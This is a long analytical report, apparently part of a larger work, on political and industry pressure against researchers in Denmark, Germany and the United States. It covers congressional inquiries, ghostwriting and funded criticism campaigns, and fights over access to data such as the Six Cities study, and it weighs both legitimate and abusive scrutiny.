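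The debate was already having such effects before the vote. Peter Lauritsen, a professor at Aarhus, said in Times Higher Education's *Danish researchers under attack ‘withdrawing from public debate’* (2021) that colleagues had received threats and would no longer defend their work in public. Olav Bertelsen, a union representative there, knew of several politicians who had contacted researchers and suggested it would be wise to keep quiet about parts of their work. Both opposed the campaign, and nobody measured how many researchers fell silent. The threats came from members of the public, so parliament was not their only cause.

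The minister became firmer after the vote. On 11 June Messerschmidt asked for an inquiry into ten years of Danish gender research, to map how much of it rested on theory without evidence. Halsboe-Jørgensen refused. She wrote on 24 June that she had a good general impression of the quality and integrity of Danish research, and that politicians had no grounds to investigate a field (Uddannelses- og Forskningsministeriet, 2021). The campaign would have had less to build on if she had given that answer in March.

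In December 2023 another member of the Danish People's Party asked, in a question published by Folketinget, for a second resolution like the first. He thought too many researchers had taken a one-sided view of the conflict in Israel.

### German minor interpellations

The far-right Alternative for Germany has similarly asked German federal and state governments how many gender studies professorships and projects they fund, and what these cost. Universities belong to the states, so state parliaments can ask about them directly, while the Bundestag can ask mostly about their federal grants. A government can usually answer from its own budget records, so the researchers may not have to do any work. But the answer gives the questioners a list of projects and costs that they can use in a campaign to end the funding.

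The centre-right group of the Christian Democrats and the Christian Social Union submitted the best-known recent interpellation on 24 February 2025, the day after it won the federal election. Its 551 questions concerned the funding and political neutrality of named organisations. Most were campaign groups and media organisations, but the list included Agora Energiewende and Agora Agrar, two think tanks that study energy and farm policy. The subject was at least partly a regulated risk, since Agora Energiewende's work bears on limits to greenhouse gas emissions.

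The group said it asked the questions because some of the organisations had taken part in protests against the Christian Democrats before the election. In the preamble it asked whether charities with public funding could lawfully do this, and cited a claim that such groups formed a "shadow structure". In March the outgoing government replied that it saw no evidence of one. It left many questions about individual organisations unanswered because of tax secrecy or because they fell outside its responsibility. The group could have raised the fair legal question of whether charities may campaign against a party without asking the same set of questions about a think tank that publishes studies of the electricity grid.

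Nobody seems to have counted the parliamentary questions that target climate, health or chemicals researchers in any country. Parliaments publish the questions, so a count would be possible, but an ordinary question about a pesticide study looks much like a hostile one. Evidence of motive and repetition would have to come from the surrounding campaign, as it did in Denmark.

### Letters, subpoenas and contempt in the United States

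Congress can go further than most parliaments, because a committee chair's letter can lead to a subpoena. If the recipient defies the subpoena, the committee and then the full House can vote to hold them in contempt and refer the case to federal prosecutors.

Most inquiries go no further than a letter. ICNL's *Congressional Investigations* (2026), a tracker of selected inquiries that affect American nonprofits, lists 24 actions between 20 March and 15 May 2026, of which 22 were letters, one was a report and one was a subpoena.

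### Joe Barton and the "hockey stick"

In June 2005 Joe Barton, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Ed Whitfield, who chaired its investigations subcommittee, wrote to the climate scientists Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes. The three had published a reconstruction of past temperatures known as the hockey stick because its graph is nearly flat for centuries and then rises steeply in the twentieth century. Barton and Whitfield cited a newspaper report that two critics had found errors in the work and had trouble getting the data.

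They gave the scientists less than three weeks to reply. Some questions were about the science, such as where the data were and whether Mann had run a particular statistical test. Others covered the scientists' careers, including every source of funding for their research. Sherwood Boehlert, a fellow Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, objected most strongly. He told Barton that the purpose seemed to be to intimidate scientists rather than to learn from them.

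Mann published his computer code, and two reviews of the work followed in 2006. Boehlert requested one from the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Its panel agreed with the critics that one statistical step could bias the shape of the curve, but found that this had little effect on the result. The panel had high confidence that the late twentieth century was warmer than any comparable period in the past 400 years. It considered the same claim plausible for the past 1,000 years, but had little confidence in claims about single years or decades that far back. Barton commissioned the other review from a statistician, Edward Wegman, who endorsed the critics' statistical objections but did not test how much they changed the curve. A journal later retracted a paper based on part of Wegman's report because the paper contained copied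 text.

Barton's letters identified a real weakness and probably sped up the release of the code. But the National Research Council settled the scientific dispute using the published work and the data, and did not need the scientists' funding histories.

### Raúl Grijalva and the climate sceptics

Ten years later a Democrat sent similar letters about academics on the other side of the climate debate. In February 2015 newspapers reported that Willie Soon, a solar physicist who doubted that humans cause most global warming, had received more than $1.2 million from fossil fuel interests and had not disclosed it in a series of papers. Greenpeace had obtained the documents behind these reports through information requests. Representative Grijalva, the senior Democrat on the House Natural Resources Committee, then wrote to seven universities, each about one academic. He said Soon's case raised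 the question of whether others who testified to Congress also had undisclosed funding.

The question was reasonable, since Congress relies on witnesses to say who pays them. But Grijalva had evidence that funding had gone undisclosed only in Soon's case, and he picked the seven academics largely because of what they had told Congress about climate change. He had no subpoena power, so he could not make the universities reply. He dropped his request for correspondence within days and never published evidence that any of the seven had hidden industry money.

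One of them was Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist at the University of Colorado who accepts that humans are warming the climate but disputes that this has made disasters costlier. He said he had never taken fossil fuel money, and that earlier attacks had led him to move his academic work away from climate. Eleven years later he was among the critics who drew Congress's attention to a climate panel at the National Academies.

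### Lamar Smith and the NOAA temperature study

Some climate data had suggested that global warming slowed after 1998. In June 2015 scientists at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a federal agency, reported in the journal *Science* that the slowdown largely disappeared once they corrected for differences in how ships and buoys measure sea temperature. Lamar Smith, the Republican chair of the House Science Committee, accused the agency of altering data to support President Obama's climate policy.

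NOAA gave the committee its data and methods, and its staff explained the corrections in briefings. In October Smith subpoenaed internal communications about the study, including those of the scientists. The agency refused to hand over the scientists' emails, saying that researchers need to be able to discuss their work candidly. Smith then said that whistleblowers had told him NOAA rushed the study. In December he temporarily narrowed his demand, and NOAA released some emails from staff who were not scientists. The committee did not vote on contempt.

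Smith never showed that anyone had manipulated the data. In January 2017 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared NOAA's new ocean record with separate records from buoys, satellites and floats, and found they agreed. A month later John Bates, a retired NOAA scientist, alleged that the study's lead author had not followed the agency's rules for archiving data. Smith treated this as confirmation of manipulation, but Bates told reporters he was not accusing anyone of tampering. The committee could have investigated his complaint about archiving without reading the scientists' emails.

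Smith used subpoenas more widely than Barton had. In July 2016 he sent them to two state attorneys general and eight environmental groups, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, over investigations into what Exxon had known about climate change. They refused to comply, and he did not seek a contempt vote against them either. In 2017 he also wrote to the World Health Organization's cancer agency about its assessment of glyphosate, a weedkiller. A recipient with good lawyers can sometimes refuse a subpoena without being held in contempt, but cannot know beforehand whether the chair will try to enforce it.

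### The House inquiry into misinformation researchers

The Stanford Internet Observatory studied how false claims and abuse spread online. During the 2020 election it worked with the University of Washington and two other organisations in the Election Integrity Partnership, which looked for false claims about voting and reported some of them to social media companies. The Observatory's subject counts only loosely as a regulated risk, because the First Amendment prevents the American government from banning most false speech.

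In March 2023 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, began writing to universities and other organisations to ask whether federal officials had used their researchers to get social media companies to remove lawful speech. That would be serious, because the government may not have private bodies censor on its behalf. Jordan subpoenaed Stanford in April, and in June he threatened to enforce the subpoena because he considered the university's response incomplete. Committee staff also questioned researchers in closed interviews.

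In November 2023 the committee's Republican staff published an interim report that accused the partnership of working with the government to censor Americans. Their best evidence was an email in which an official at one of the partner organisations wrote that they had set up the partnership at the request of a federal cybersecurity agency. The researchers replied that the idea had come from Stanford students and that the companies made their own decisions. By the partnership's count, the companies labelled, restricted or removed about 35 per cent of the links it reported. The inquiry documented close contact between the researchers and officials, but did not show that the government had directed the partnership's reports or that the companies had to act on them.

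By the summer of 2024 the observatory had lost most of its staff. Its founding director, Alex Stamos, had left in late 2023, and Stanford had not renewed the contract of its research manager, Renée DiResta. The technology newsletter *Platformer* reported that the university was dismantling the observatory and had spent millions of dollars on legal costs. Stanford denied that it was closing the observatory and said work on child safety would continue. Jordan welcomed the news as a victory for free speech.

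The House inquiry was only one of the causes. Activists had also sued the researchers, and the observatory's founding grants were running out. But legal costs and political attacks make it harder to find new donors, so these causes are hard to separate. The federal government later withdrew money from the field. In May 2025 an official working on cuts at the National Science Foundation wrote that the White House had sent him a list of "misinformation related grants that should be terminated", according to FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations*. He did not connect the list to Jordan's inquiry in that message.

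### The National Academies, 2026

In 2025 and 2026, House Republicans investigated three pieces of climate work at the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine: a rapid review of the evidence that greenhouse gases endanger public health, a chapter on climate science in a manual for judges, and a report on attribution, the science of estimating how much climate change contributed to a particular heatwave or flood. Attribution studies can support lawsuits against fossil fuel companies, including one in Oregon that seeks more than $51 billion, so the industry has a financial stake in whether courts accept them.

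Pressure on the attribution panel began long before Congress wrote to it. On the day of the panel's first private meeting in November 2024, Pielke, by then at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, accused the Academies of "stealth advocacy". He pointed out that two panel members worked with organisations whose leaders supported climate lawsuits. Argus Insight, an opposition research firm, later filed at least nine records requests with public universities employing panel members. Hiar, Clark and Harvey (2026), in *Inside the campaign to discredit a key climate science report*, could not establish who had hired the firm.

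Two of the panel's 15 members left early on. Monica Sanders, a law professor, resigned at its first public meeting because she feared that records requests would expose her other legal work. The Academies removed Delta Merner, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, on the day an oil industry website repeated Pielke's criticism of her. Kevin Smiley, a sociologist at Louisiana State University, learned only from a reporter that his university had searched his emails and given them to Argus. Hiar and colleagues found that the files contained an agenda with a question about how the study could contribute to the use of attribution science in litigation. The National Science Foundation had said openly when it funded the study that the results "may inform legal and financial consequences", so the agenda is less damaging than it looks on its own.

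On 21 April 2026 Brian Babin, chair of the House Science Committee, and two subcommittee chairs wrote to the president of the Academies about the panel. They alleged that members had ties to nonprofits that support climate lawsuits, and that these ties gave "the appearance of impropriety". They asked 11 questions and set a deadline of 8 May (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They wanted all records on how the Academies had chosen the panel, an explanation of a recent change to the Academies' rules on conflicts of interest, and the reason only four of the panel's 36 meetings had been open to the public.

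The document instructions went much further than the questions. They covered the period from 1 January 2010, although the Academies set up the panel in 2024, and stated that the committee did not recognise even the confidentiality of lawyer-client communications. They also warned that a recipient who failed to explain missing documents would lose any objection "to the subpoena", though there was no subpoena. The committee seems to have attached a standard form, but a recipient could easily mistake a voluntary request for an order.

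The chairmen's evidence against individual members was weak. They named Joyce Kimutai, a Kenyan meteorologist who had taken part in a training programme for judges, and Kevin Reed, an American climate scientist who had received awards for teaching in another. They treated this teaching as involvement in litigation. Their questions about the Academies' conflict-of-interest rules were better. The Academies can disqualify a member for a financial conflict but, according to the letter, need only disclose a professional or political one. Government sources provide about 85 per cent of the Academies' money, which gives Congress a legitimate interest in how they choose their experts. Babin may have a conflict of interest too, since Hiar and colleagues calculate that he has raised over $480,000 from the oil and gas industry since 2014.

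The Academies handed over some material and withheld the rest as privileged or confidential. They published the attribution report in mid-July. That month the chairmen wrote again to reject the broad claims of privilege and set a new deadline of 31 July. They argued that until they had all the documents, policymakers should weigh the findings "in light of the unresolved questions surrounding their development", according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *SST Leaders Press National Academies for Requested Documents in Ongoing Oversight Investigation* (2026). The chairmen were treating their unfinished inquiry as a reason to doubt the report, although the committee had not yet shown anything wrong with it.

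The Academies announced the rapid review in August 2025, days after the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health. James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, called the review "a blatant partisan act", according to E&E News' *Republicans probe National Academies’ ‘partisan’ climate review*. He investigated it, asked for the documents and received nearly 1,500 pages. In a second letter, dated 28 August 2026, Comer (2026) argued that the documents showed bias from the start.

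One of Comer's main pieces of evidence does not support his claim that the Academies had settled the result when they announced the review. He cites a press release that called the evidence of harm "beyond scientific dispute". His own footnote dates it to 17 September 2025, when the Academies published the finished report, so the phrase was the review's conclusion.

Other documents are more awkward for the Academies. In an internal memo, they promised to leave out experts who had publicly taken strong positions that might look political, yet according to Comer many of those chosen had made public statements in line with the review's findings. The Academies kept one scientist, Inez Fung, off the drafting committee because of possible bias and then made her a peer reviewer. Their president had told a donor that the government's case rested on "a very biased report from a handful of climate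 deniers". This suggests that the Academies applied their own rules on balance unevenly, but it doesn't show that the review got the science wrong. Comer gave them until 11 September to produce the remaining documents, including minutes of closed meetings, and threatened to compel them if they refused.

The most serious fault concerned the judges' manual. The House Judiciary Committee published emails about the climate chapter in an interim staff report at the end of September 2026. Pielke recounts in *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies* that the Academies first invited Michael Burger to write the chapter, although he also worked for a law firm that sues oil companies. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' education agency and co-publisher of the manual, had him removed as an author because of this conflict of interest. Burger kept helping to draft and edit the chapter "behind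 the scenes", in his own words. Pielke has long criticised the Academies, and he notes that a footnote in the chapter acknowledged an article that Burger had led. Even so, judges would have wanted to know that a lawyer with a stake in such cases had helped to write their guide.

The Academies gave way on the chapter before any committee issued a subpoena. The Federal Judicial Center had dropped it early in the year after Republican attorneys general complained, but the Academies kept it on their website. In May House Republicans asked the administration to consider barring the Academies from all federal funding, and in July President Trump ordered officials to look at their contracts and grants. Clark (2026) reports in *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* that the Academies took the chapter down on 7 August and announced an independent review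 of how they had produced it. A threat to funding can matter more than a contempt charge to an institution that depends so heavily on government money.

In November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. According to National Law Review's *From 'Lawyer Up' to 'Subpoenas'* (2026), new chairs are likely to follow up the letters they wrote in the minority with investigations and subpoenas. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, is in line to succeed Babin in January. In FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*, she said she would investigate the administration's cuts to research. As chair, she could also decide whether the committee still wants the attribution panel's documents.

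## How does funded criticism work, and how did it reach the rules on evidence?

A company can weaken a study it dislikes by paying people to criticise the work or the researcher, without help from a court or a friendly legislator. Some of the criticism may be right. Tobacco companies attacked the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 1992 assessment of second-hand smoke, and the agency revised it because some of their objections were valid. Bero writes in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that the report improved as a result, but that the volume of industry comments probably delayed it.

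### The methods

A company can commission a reanalysis of a study's original data. In 1987 a Chinese doctor, Zhang JianDong, reported high rates of stomach cancer in villages with chromium in their well water. Ten years later a reanalysis under his name, in the *Journal of Occupational and Environmental Medicine*, concluded that chromium was probably not the cause. Consultants at ChemRisk had helped to produce and write it but were not listed as authors, a practice known as ghostwriting. Their client, Pacific Gas and Electric, was fighting lawsuits over chromium in Californian water. The journal retracted the paper in 2006 because it had not disclosed the consultants' role or the client's.

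Companies also organise letters to journals. In 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini claimed that rats developed more tumours if they ate genetically modified maize or drank water containing the weedkiller Roundup. A scientist at Monsanto, which made both products, later wrote in a review of his own performance that he had "facilitated" letters from outside experts to the journal, which retracted the paper in 2013. The criticism in the letters was sound, because the study used only ten rats of each sex per group, from a strain that often develops tumours anyway. But readers could not tell that Monsanto had helped to arrange the letters.

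Complaining to a researcher's employer puts more direct pressure on the researcher. In 1999 John Buse, a diabetes specialist at the University of North Carolina, warned in talks that the new drug Avandia might harm the heart. Executives at its manufacturer, SmithKline Beecham, complained to the head of his department, and Buse signed a letter softening his remarks. Staff of the Senate Finance Committee published the company's emails about him in 2007. The company denied that it had intimidated him. Regulators restricted the drug in 2010 and lifted most of the restrictions in 2013, after a reanalysis of a large trial found no clear increase in heart attacks. Buse's warning may therefore have been wrong, but he had raised a reasonable question that others needed to investigate.

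Paid experts have also filed misconduct complaints. In 1991 two psychologists whom lead companies had hired as expert witnesses accused Herbert Needleman of misconduct in his research on lead and children's intelligence. His university and a federal office found mistakes in the work but no misconduct.

Attacks on character, such as R.J. Reynolds's claims of fraud against the Joe Camel researchers, aim to make people distrust everything a scientist publishes.

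In *The science of spin*, Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021) compared five campaigns, run by the tobacco industry, the coal industry, the sugar industry, the chemical company Syngenta, and the Marshall Institute (a think tank that played down climate change) together with scientists close to it. Starting with tobacco, they listed each deceptive tactic they found in books, journal articles, journalism and legal documents. They then looked for the same tactics in the other four cases and added new ones.

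Their list has 28 tactics, and all five campaigns used five of them: attacking a study's design over minor flaws, recruiting reputable supporters, misrepresenting data, using exaggerated language and influencing government. Only two campaigns attacked opponents personally, and only two abused requests for data. Most of this activity therefore looks like ordinary scientific argument. *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation* describes how two tobacco companies argued against plain cigarette packs in Britain. The companies held the published studies to unrealistic standards and left out the industry's own research on packaging.

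Goldberg and Vandenberg call the five shared tactics the most effective, but their evidence shows only that these tactics were common. They chose campaigns they already considered harmful and did not compare them with honest disputes, so the list cannot show how often honest critics use the same tactics. They acknowledge that some of the tactics have legitimate uses, and that a campaign may appear not to have used a tactic because nobody has released the documents. The total of 28 also depends on how one divides up the conduct. *The Science for Profit Model*, a similar classification, has 19 strategies.

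### Syngenta and Tyrone Hayes

Tyrone Hayes, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, studied the weedkiller atrazine for its manufacturer, which later became part of Syngenta. He left that project in 2000 and repeated the work independently. In 2002 he reported that up to a fifth of African clawed frogs developed abnormal sex organs in water with 0.1 parts per billion of atrazine, a thirtieth of the American limit for drinking water. In 2010 he reported that 2.5 parts per billion had turned about one in ten genetically male frogs into females that could produce viable eggs.

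Water utilities sued Syngenta over atrazine in drinking water, and the company settled in 2012 for $105 million. The lawsuit made internal documents public, which Clare Howard described for the news site 100Reporters in 2013 and Rachel Aviv in *The New Yorker* in 2014. Syngenta's communications team had listed four goals, the first of which was "discredit Hayes". In her notes, the communications manager suggested asking journals to retract his work, setting a trap to make him sue, and investigating his wife. She also wrote about his childhood and his need for admiration. The documents do not show that Syngenta carried out all of her suggestions.

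Hayes also behaved badly, sending Syngenta's staff taunting and sometimes obscene emails. In 2010 the company published them and filed an ethics complaint with his university. Syngenta had a legitimate complaint about the emails, but the emails had no bearing on how atrazine affects frogs.

That scientific question is still in dispute. Syngenta paid for a large experiment in two laboratories, using a design EPA had asked for, and the researchers found no effect on the frogs' sexual development at atrazine concentrations from 0.01 to 100 parts per billion. EPA relied on this experiment in 2007 when it decided it needed no more tests. An EPA official had also told Minnesota legislators in 2005 that the agency had not seen the raw data from further experiments that Hayes said confirmed his findings. Releasing all his raw data would have helped his case far more than the emails did. But a 2010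 literature review by Jason Rohr and Krista McCoy found changes in the sex organs of fish or amphibians in seven of ten studies. Hayes's general claim that atrazine can disrupt sexual development has more support than his exact results at very low doses.

### Monsanto and the International Agency for Research on Cancer

In March 2015 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Its panel of 17 experts found limited evidence of cancer in people, sufficient evidence in animals, and strong evidence that glyphosate can damage DNA.

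Monsanto had prepared its response before the panel met, when it could not yet have known the panel's reasons. A plan from February 2015, which cancer patients' lawyers later obtained in lawsuits over Roundup, included the instruction to "orchestrate outcry" at the decision. That month one of the company's scientists, William Heydens, suggested in an email that Monsanto could save money on a new paper by writing it and letting outside experts "edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that the company had done the same with a 2000 review of glyphosate's safety.

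Monsanto denied ghostwriting the 2000 review and pointed out that the authors had thanked its scientists in the acknowledgements. The journal retracted the review in late 2025, partly because of doubts about who had written it. Monsanto also paid for an expert panel that published papers in 2016 rejecting IARC's conclusion. The authors declared that no Monsanto employee had reviewed their manuscripts, but emails showed that Heydens had edited some of the text. In 2018 the journal that had published the panel's papers issued corrections and an expression of concern.

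The classification also led to the same kinds of pressure as in earlier cases. A conservative legal group sent information requests to American universities for panel members' correspondence, and Monsanto's lawyers subpoenaed some members. In September 2016 Jason Chaffetz, chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to the head of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to question its funding of IARC. In letters to IARC in late 2017, Lamar Smith asked the agency to send a witness to a hearing and suggested that American funding might depend on its cooperation. IARC's director, Christopher Wild, answered the criticisms in writing but sent no witness to the hearing, which Smith held in February 2018.

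Some of the objections to IARC's finding were serious. IARC judges whether a substance can cause cancer at all, not how likely it is to do so at the doses people receive, and many news reports missed the difference. But that difference does not explain the whole disagreement, because the European Food Safety Authority concluded in November 2015 that glyphosate was unlikely to be a cancer hazard. EPA reached a similar conclusion, although a federal appeals court found in 2022 that the agency had not justified it properly.

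The panel's chair, Aaron Blair, also knew of unpublished data from a large study of American farmers that showed no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. IARC's rules barred the panel from using unpublished data. Blair said under oath that the data would have affected its analysis. The study, published in 2018, covered more than 54,000 people who applied pesticides and found no link with that cancer. The following year Luoping Zhang and colleagues combined it with five other studies and estimated a 41 per cent higher risk in the most heavily exposed people. Soon after the panel's decision, one of its advisers, Christopher Portier, began working for lawyers who were suing Monsanto. He did not vote on the classification, but his new work gave Monsanto another way to question the panel's independence.

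Congress could fairly ask about the unpublished data and about IARC's rules on conflicts of interest. Monsanto's undisclosed role in writing papers made these questions harder to settle, because readers could no longer assume that a paper defending glyphosate was independent.

### The Six Cities study

The fight over air pollution research was about access to the data. In the Harvard Six Cities study, Douglas Dockery and colleagues followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. They reported in 1993 that death rates were 26 per cent higher in the city with the most fine particles than in the city with the fewest, after allowing for factors such as smoking. In 1995, a study of 552,138 adults, using American Cancer Society data, reported a 17 per cent difference. The EPA relied partly on these results when it set new limits on fine particles in 1997.

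Industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists wanted the original data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. Harvard and the American Cancer Society therefore asked the Health Effects Institute, which gets half its money from EPA and half from the motor industry, to organise an independent reanalysis.

The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how the institute tried to make the reanalysis acceptable to both sides. The institute appointed a panel of nine experts, which chose the analysts by open competition. Thirteen teams applied, and the panel picked one led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. It screened candidates for close ties to the original researchers and for work that promoted a position on the new limits. The original researchers supplied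 their data and answered questions but took no part in the new analysis. Everyone signed an agreement to keep the study participants' records confidential and in a secure computing facility.

Krewski's team first checked a sample of the original records and repeated the published calculations. It found a few errors, none of which made a material difference.

| Study | Original relative risk of death | Relative risk in the reanalysis |
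|---|---|---|
| Six Cities | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| American Cancer Society | 1.17 | 1.18 |

A relative risk of 1.26 means a death rate 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one.

The team then tried other statistical models and added factors that the original researchers had left out, such as physical activity, income and the number of hospital beds in a city. Most of these changes made little difference, but in the larger study, the link between particles and deaths weakened when the team allowed for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, or for similarities between neighbouring cities. In the Six Cities data, the link weakened substantially when the team accounted for the decline in pollution over the years, though it remained statistically significant. The link was stronger among people who had not finished high school.

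The reanalysis therefore confirmed the basic finding but left open how much of the harm came from fine particles and how much from other pollutants. The Health Effects Institute also warned that no single study of this kind can prove cause. Laden, Schwartz and colleagues followed the Six Cities participants for another eight years and found that death rates fell as the air became cleaner (*Reduction in Fine Particulate Air Pollution and Mortality*, 2006).

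### The tobacco industry and the data laws

In October 1998, while Krewski's team was still at work, Congress passed a huge spending bill that included a short amendment by Senator Richard Shelby. The amendment required federal agencies to make "all data produced" with their research grants available under the Freedom of Information Act. Until then, because of a 1980 Supreme Court ruling, the public generally could not use the Act to get data that a grant-holder had never given to the government.

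The tobacco industry had been working towards such a law. *Legislating "sound science"* (Baba, Cook and colleagues, 2005) used internal company documents to show that Philip Morris wanted data it could reanalyse to dispute the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. The company formed coalitions with other industries, sponsored meetings on "research integrity" and drafted language for the new laws. Génération Sans Tabac's *Trump and "junk science"* quotes a Philip Morris document that called the dispute over second-hand smoke "remarkably similar" to the one over air pollution. The air pollution dispute gave the company allies in industries that had no reason to defend cigarettes.

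The White House budget office, which had to implement the Shelby Amendment, received thousands of comments and narrowed the amendment's scope. Russo notes in *Debating Shelby* that the office reaffirmed the Freedom of Information Act's protections for privacy and trade secrets. The office also required disclosure only of data behind published findings that an agency had used in a regulation or similar decision, and applied the change only to new grants and renewals. The amendment therefore did not open the Six Cities records.

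The Information Quality Act, also called the Data Quality Act, followed in December 2000, also as part of a spending bill. It requires agencies to ensure the "quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity" of the information they publish and to answer complaints about it. Jim Tozzi, a former budget official who ran the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, wrote the act. He later said there was "no doubt that we were funded by industry", according to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *Learning to Love the Data Quality Act*. TipSheet, a newsletter for environmental journalists, reported that Philip Morris alone had paid him about $65,000 a month.

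One early complaint concerned the weedkiller atrazine. In November 2002 Tozzi's group, the Kansas Corn Growers Association and the Triazine Network, a coalition that defends atrazine, asked EPA to correct a report on the chemical's hormonal effects. They argued that the tests behind these findings had not been properly validated, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Data Quality's First Test*. EPA rejected the argument that the Act barred it from using such tests. But it put off a final decision on the hormonal effects until it had new studies, according to the Center's *Data Quality Cases and Decisions Begin to Mount*. EPA already had scientific reasons to wait, so the delay does not prove that the complaint worked.

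The Act proved weaker in court. In 2006 a federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit by the Salt Institute and the US Chamber of Commerce, which wanted data from a trial on salt and blood pressure. The judges held that the Act gave the two groups no legal right to the data or to accurate information. Companies could still complain to an agency, but it was hard to take a complaint further.

Both laws apply to research that the government funds or publishes, and mostly don't cover a company's own studies. A drug or tobacco company could therefore demand a government-funded researcher's data without having to publish its own. Lisa Bero, one of Baba's co-authors, argued in UCSF's *Unprecedented industry-backed laws limit public safety, study shows* (2005) that any such law should cover industry research at least as strictly.

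### The case for open data

Whether the data should be open does not depend on the tobacco industry's motives. A health study can lead to rules that cost companies and consumers a lot of money, so they have a fair claim to know whether the study is sound. Peer reviewers rarely see the raw data, so they can miss coding errors or even invented patients. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study, supposedly of 96,000 hospital patients, that linked the drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths from covid-19. The World Health Organization paused part of a trial within days. The company that supplied the records would not let independent auditors examine them, and the authors retracted the paper within two weeks of publication.

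The same argument applies to honest research, because even careful scientists make mistakes that they cannot always find on their own. Taxpayers also have a claim to the data from work they have paid for. Companies that want to sell a pesticide in the United States must give EPA detailed study reports, including results for individual animals. They can reasonably ask why an academic study that may restrict their product should face less scrutiny. A promise of confidentiality is not a sufficient reason, since Krewski's team checked the Six Cities study without making anyone's medical history public.

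Wagner replies in *The "Bad Science" Fiction* that supporters of the Shelby Amendment and the Information Quality Act never showed that bad science was leading to bad regulation. The Six Cities reanalysis supports her argument, since the original numbers were right. But EPA's critics could not have known that in 1997, and a law that opens data to checking may be worth having even if most studies pass.

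A stronger objection is that the Freedom of Information Act is a poor way to give access to data. Halim reports in *A Data Access Conundrum* that Wendy Baldwin, then a deputy director of NIH, called the Act "too crude an instrument" for sharing scientific data. A document released under the Act is available to everybody, whereas Krewski's team worked under a contract that forbade it to pass on the records. Removing names may not protect participants, because someone could identify them from their date of death, age and town. For sensitive health studies, independent analysts with controlled access can provide most of the benefits of open data. Such checks take time and money, however, and the Six Cities reanalysis took about three years from Harvard's request to the final report.

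### The 2021 rule and the 2025 order

Demands for the Six Cities data continued after the reanalysis. In August 2013 Lamar Smith's committee subpoenaed EPA for the records behind the two air pollution studies. Smith then promoted the Secret Science Reform Act, which would have limited EPA to studies whose data outsiders could analyse. The Intercept's *Republicans Want to Make the EPA Great Again by Gutting Health Regulations* (2017) traces the idea to tobacco industry strategists of the 1990s. The House passed versions of the bill in 2014, 2015 and 2017, but the Senate never did.

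EPA then adopted a similar policy by itself, in a rule published on 6 January 2021. It would give less weight to a study of how a dose affects health if the underlying data were not available for independent checking. AM 920 The Answer's *How Trump’s ‘gold standard’ politicizes federal science* points out that many pollution limits rely on studies with confidential patient data. The final rule did not ban such studies, and the head of the agency could grant exemptions. But the rule could have weakened the evidence for a limit even after a confidential check like Krewski's had confirmed the study.

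The rule lasted less than a month. EPA had treated it as internal procedure so that it could take effect at once. A federal judge in Montana decided it was a substantive rule, which meant EPA lacked the legal authority it had claimed. On 1 February he annulled the rule at the request of the new Biden administration, without deciding whether it was good scientific policy.

President Trump's order of 23 May 2025, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (White House, 2025), extended the idea to the whole federal government. It directs agencies to judge each piece of evidence by criteria that include replicability, peer review and "transparency and reliability of data". Agencies must also publish the data behind influential scientific information, with exceptions for privacy and confidential business information. They could use the transparency criterion to give less weight to a study with confidential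 data, though the order does not require them to reject it.

The order makes a senior appointee in each agency responsible for handling alleged violations. It also revoked the Biden administration's policies against political interference in research, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2025). An official with a political stake in the result could therefore help decide whether a study meets these criteria.

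The White House gave agencies until 22 August 2025 to report on their plans, according to Reilly (2025) in *Implementation of Trump’s science executive order prioritizes AI*. The Department of Energy, NIH and the National Science Foundation published theirs, and EPA went back to its 2012 policy on scientific integrity, according to STM's *Agencies start to release ‘Gold Standard Science’ approaches*. In June 2026, Gehrke and Pacenza of the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, which monitors changes to federal websites, reviewed the first year in *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression*. They accuse agencies of using the vague standard to justify removing scientific information from public view and casting doubt on established science.

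EPA's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026) gives the agency's own account of the six months to January 2026. It lists eleven activities, some of them routine. Three renewed advisory committee charters, and another is a pilot project to track cover crops by satellite. EPA was still developing ways to measure the policy's effectiveness and a general training course for its staff.

The most important item, a proposed rule on how EPA assesses chemicals already on the market, would adopt the order's definition of the weight of scientific evidence. The rule would also let EPA choose which uses and routes of exposure to examine, and consider workers' protective equipment when judging risk. EPA lists the proposal under reproducibility, transparency and peer review, although these two changes concern which risks the agency counts and have little to do with data quality. None of the eleven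 activities sets aside a health study because its data are confidential, which was the main fear of the 2021 rule's opponents.

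## What does the pressure do to researchers and their work?

Organised pressure takes up researchers' time and money. It can also change what they study, keep them out of public debate and harm their health or careers. Bills and letters provide evidence of the time and money spent, but nobody records the studies that researchers decide not to start, so most of the evidence on the other effects comes from asking researchers what they did.

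### Time and legal costs

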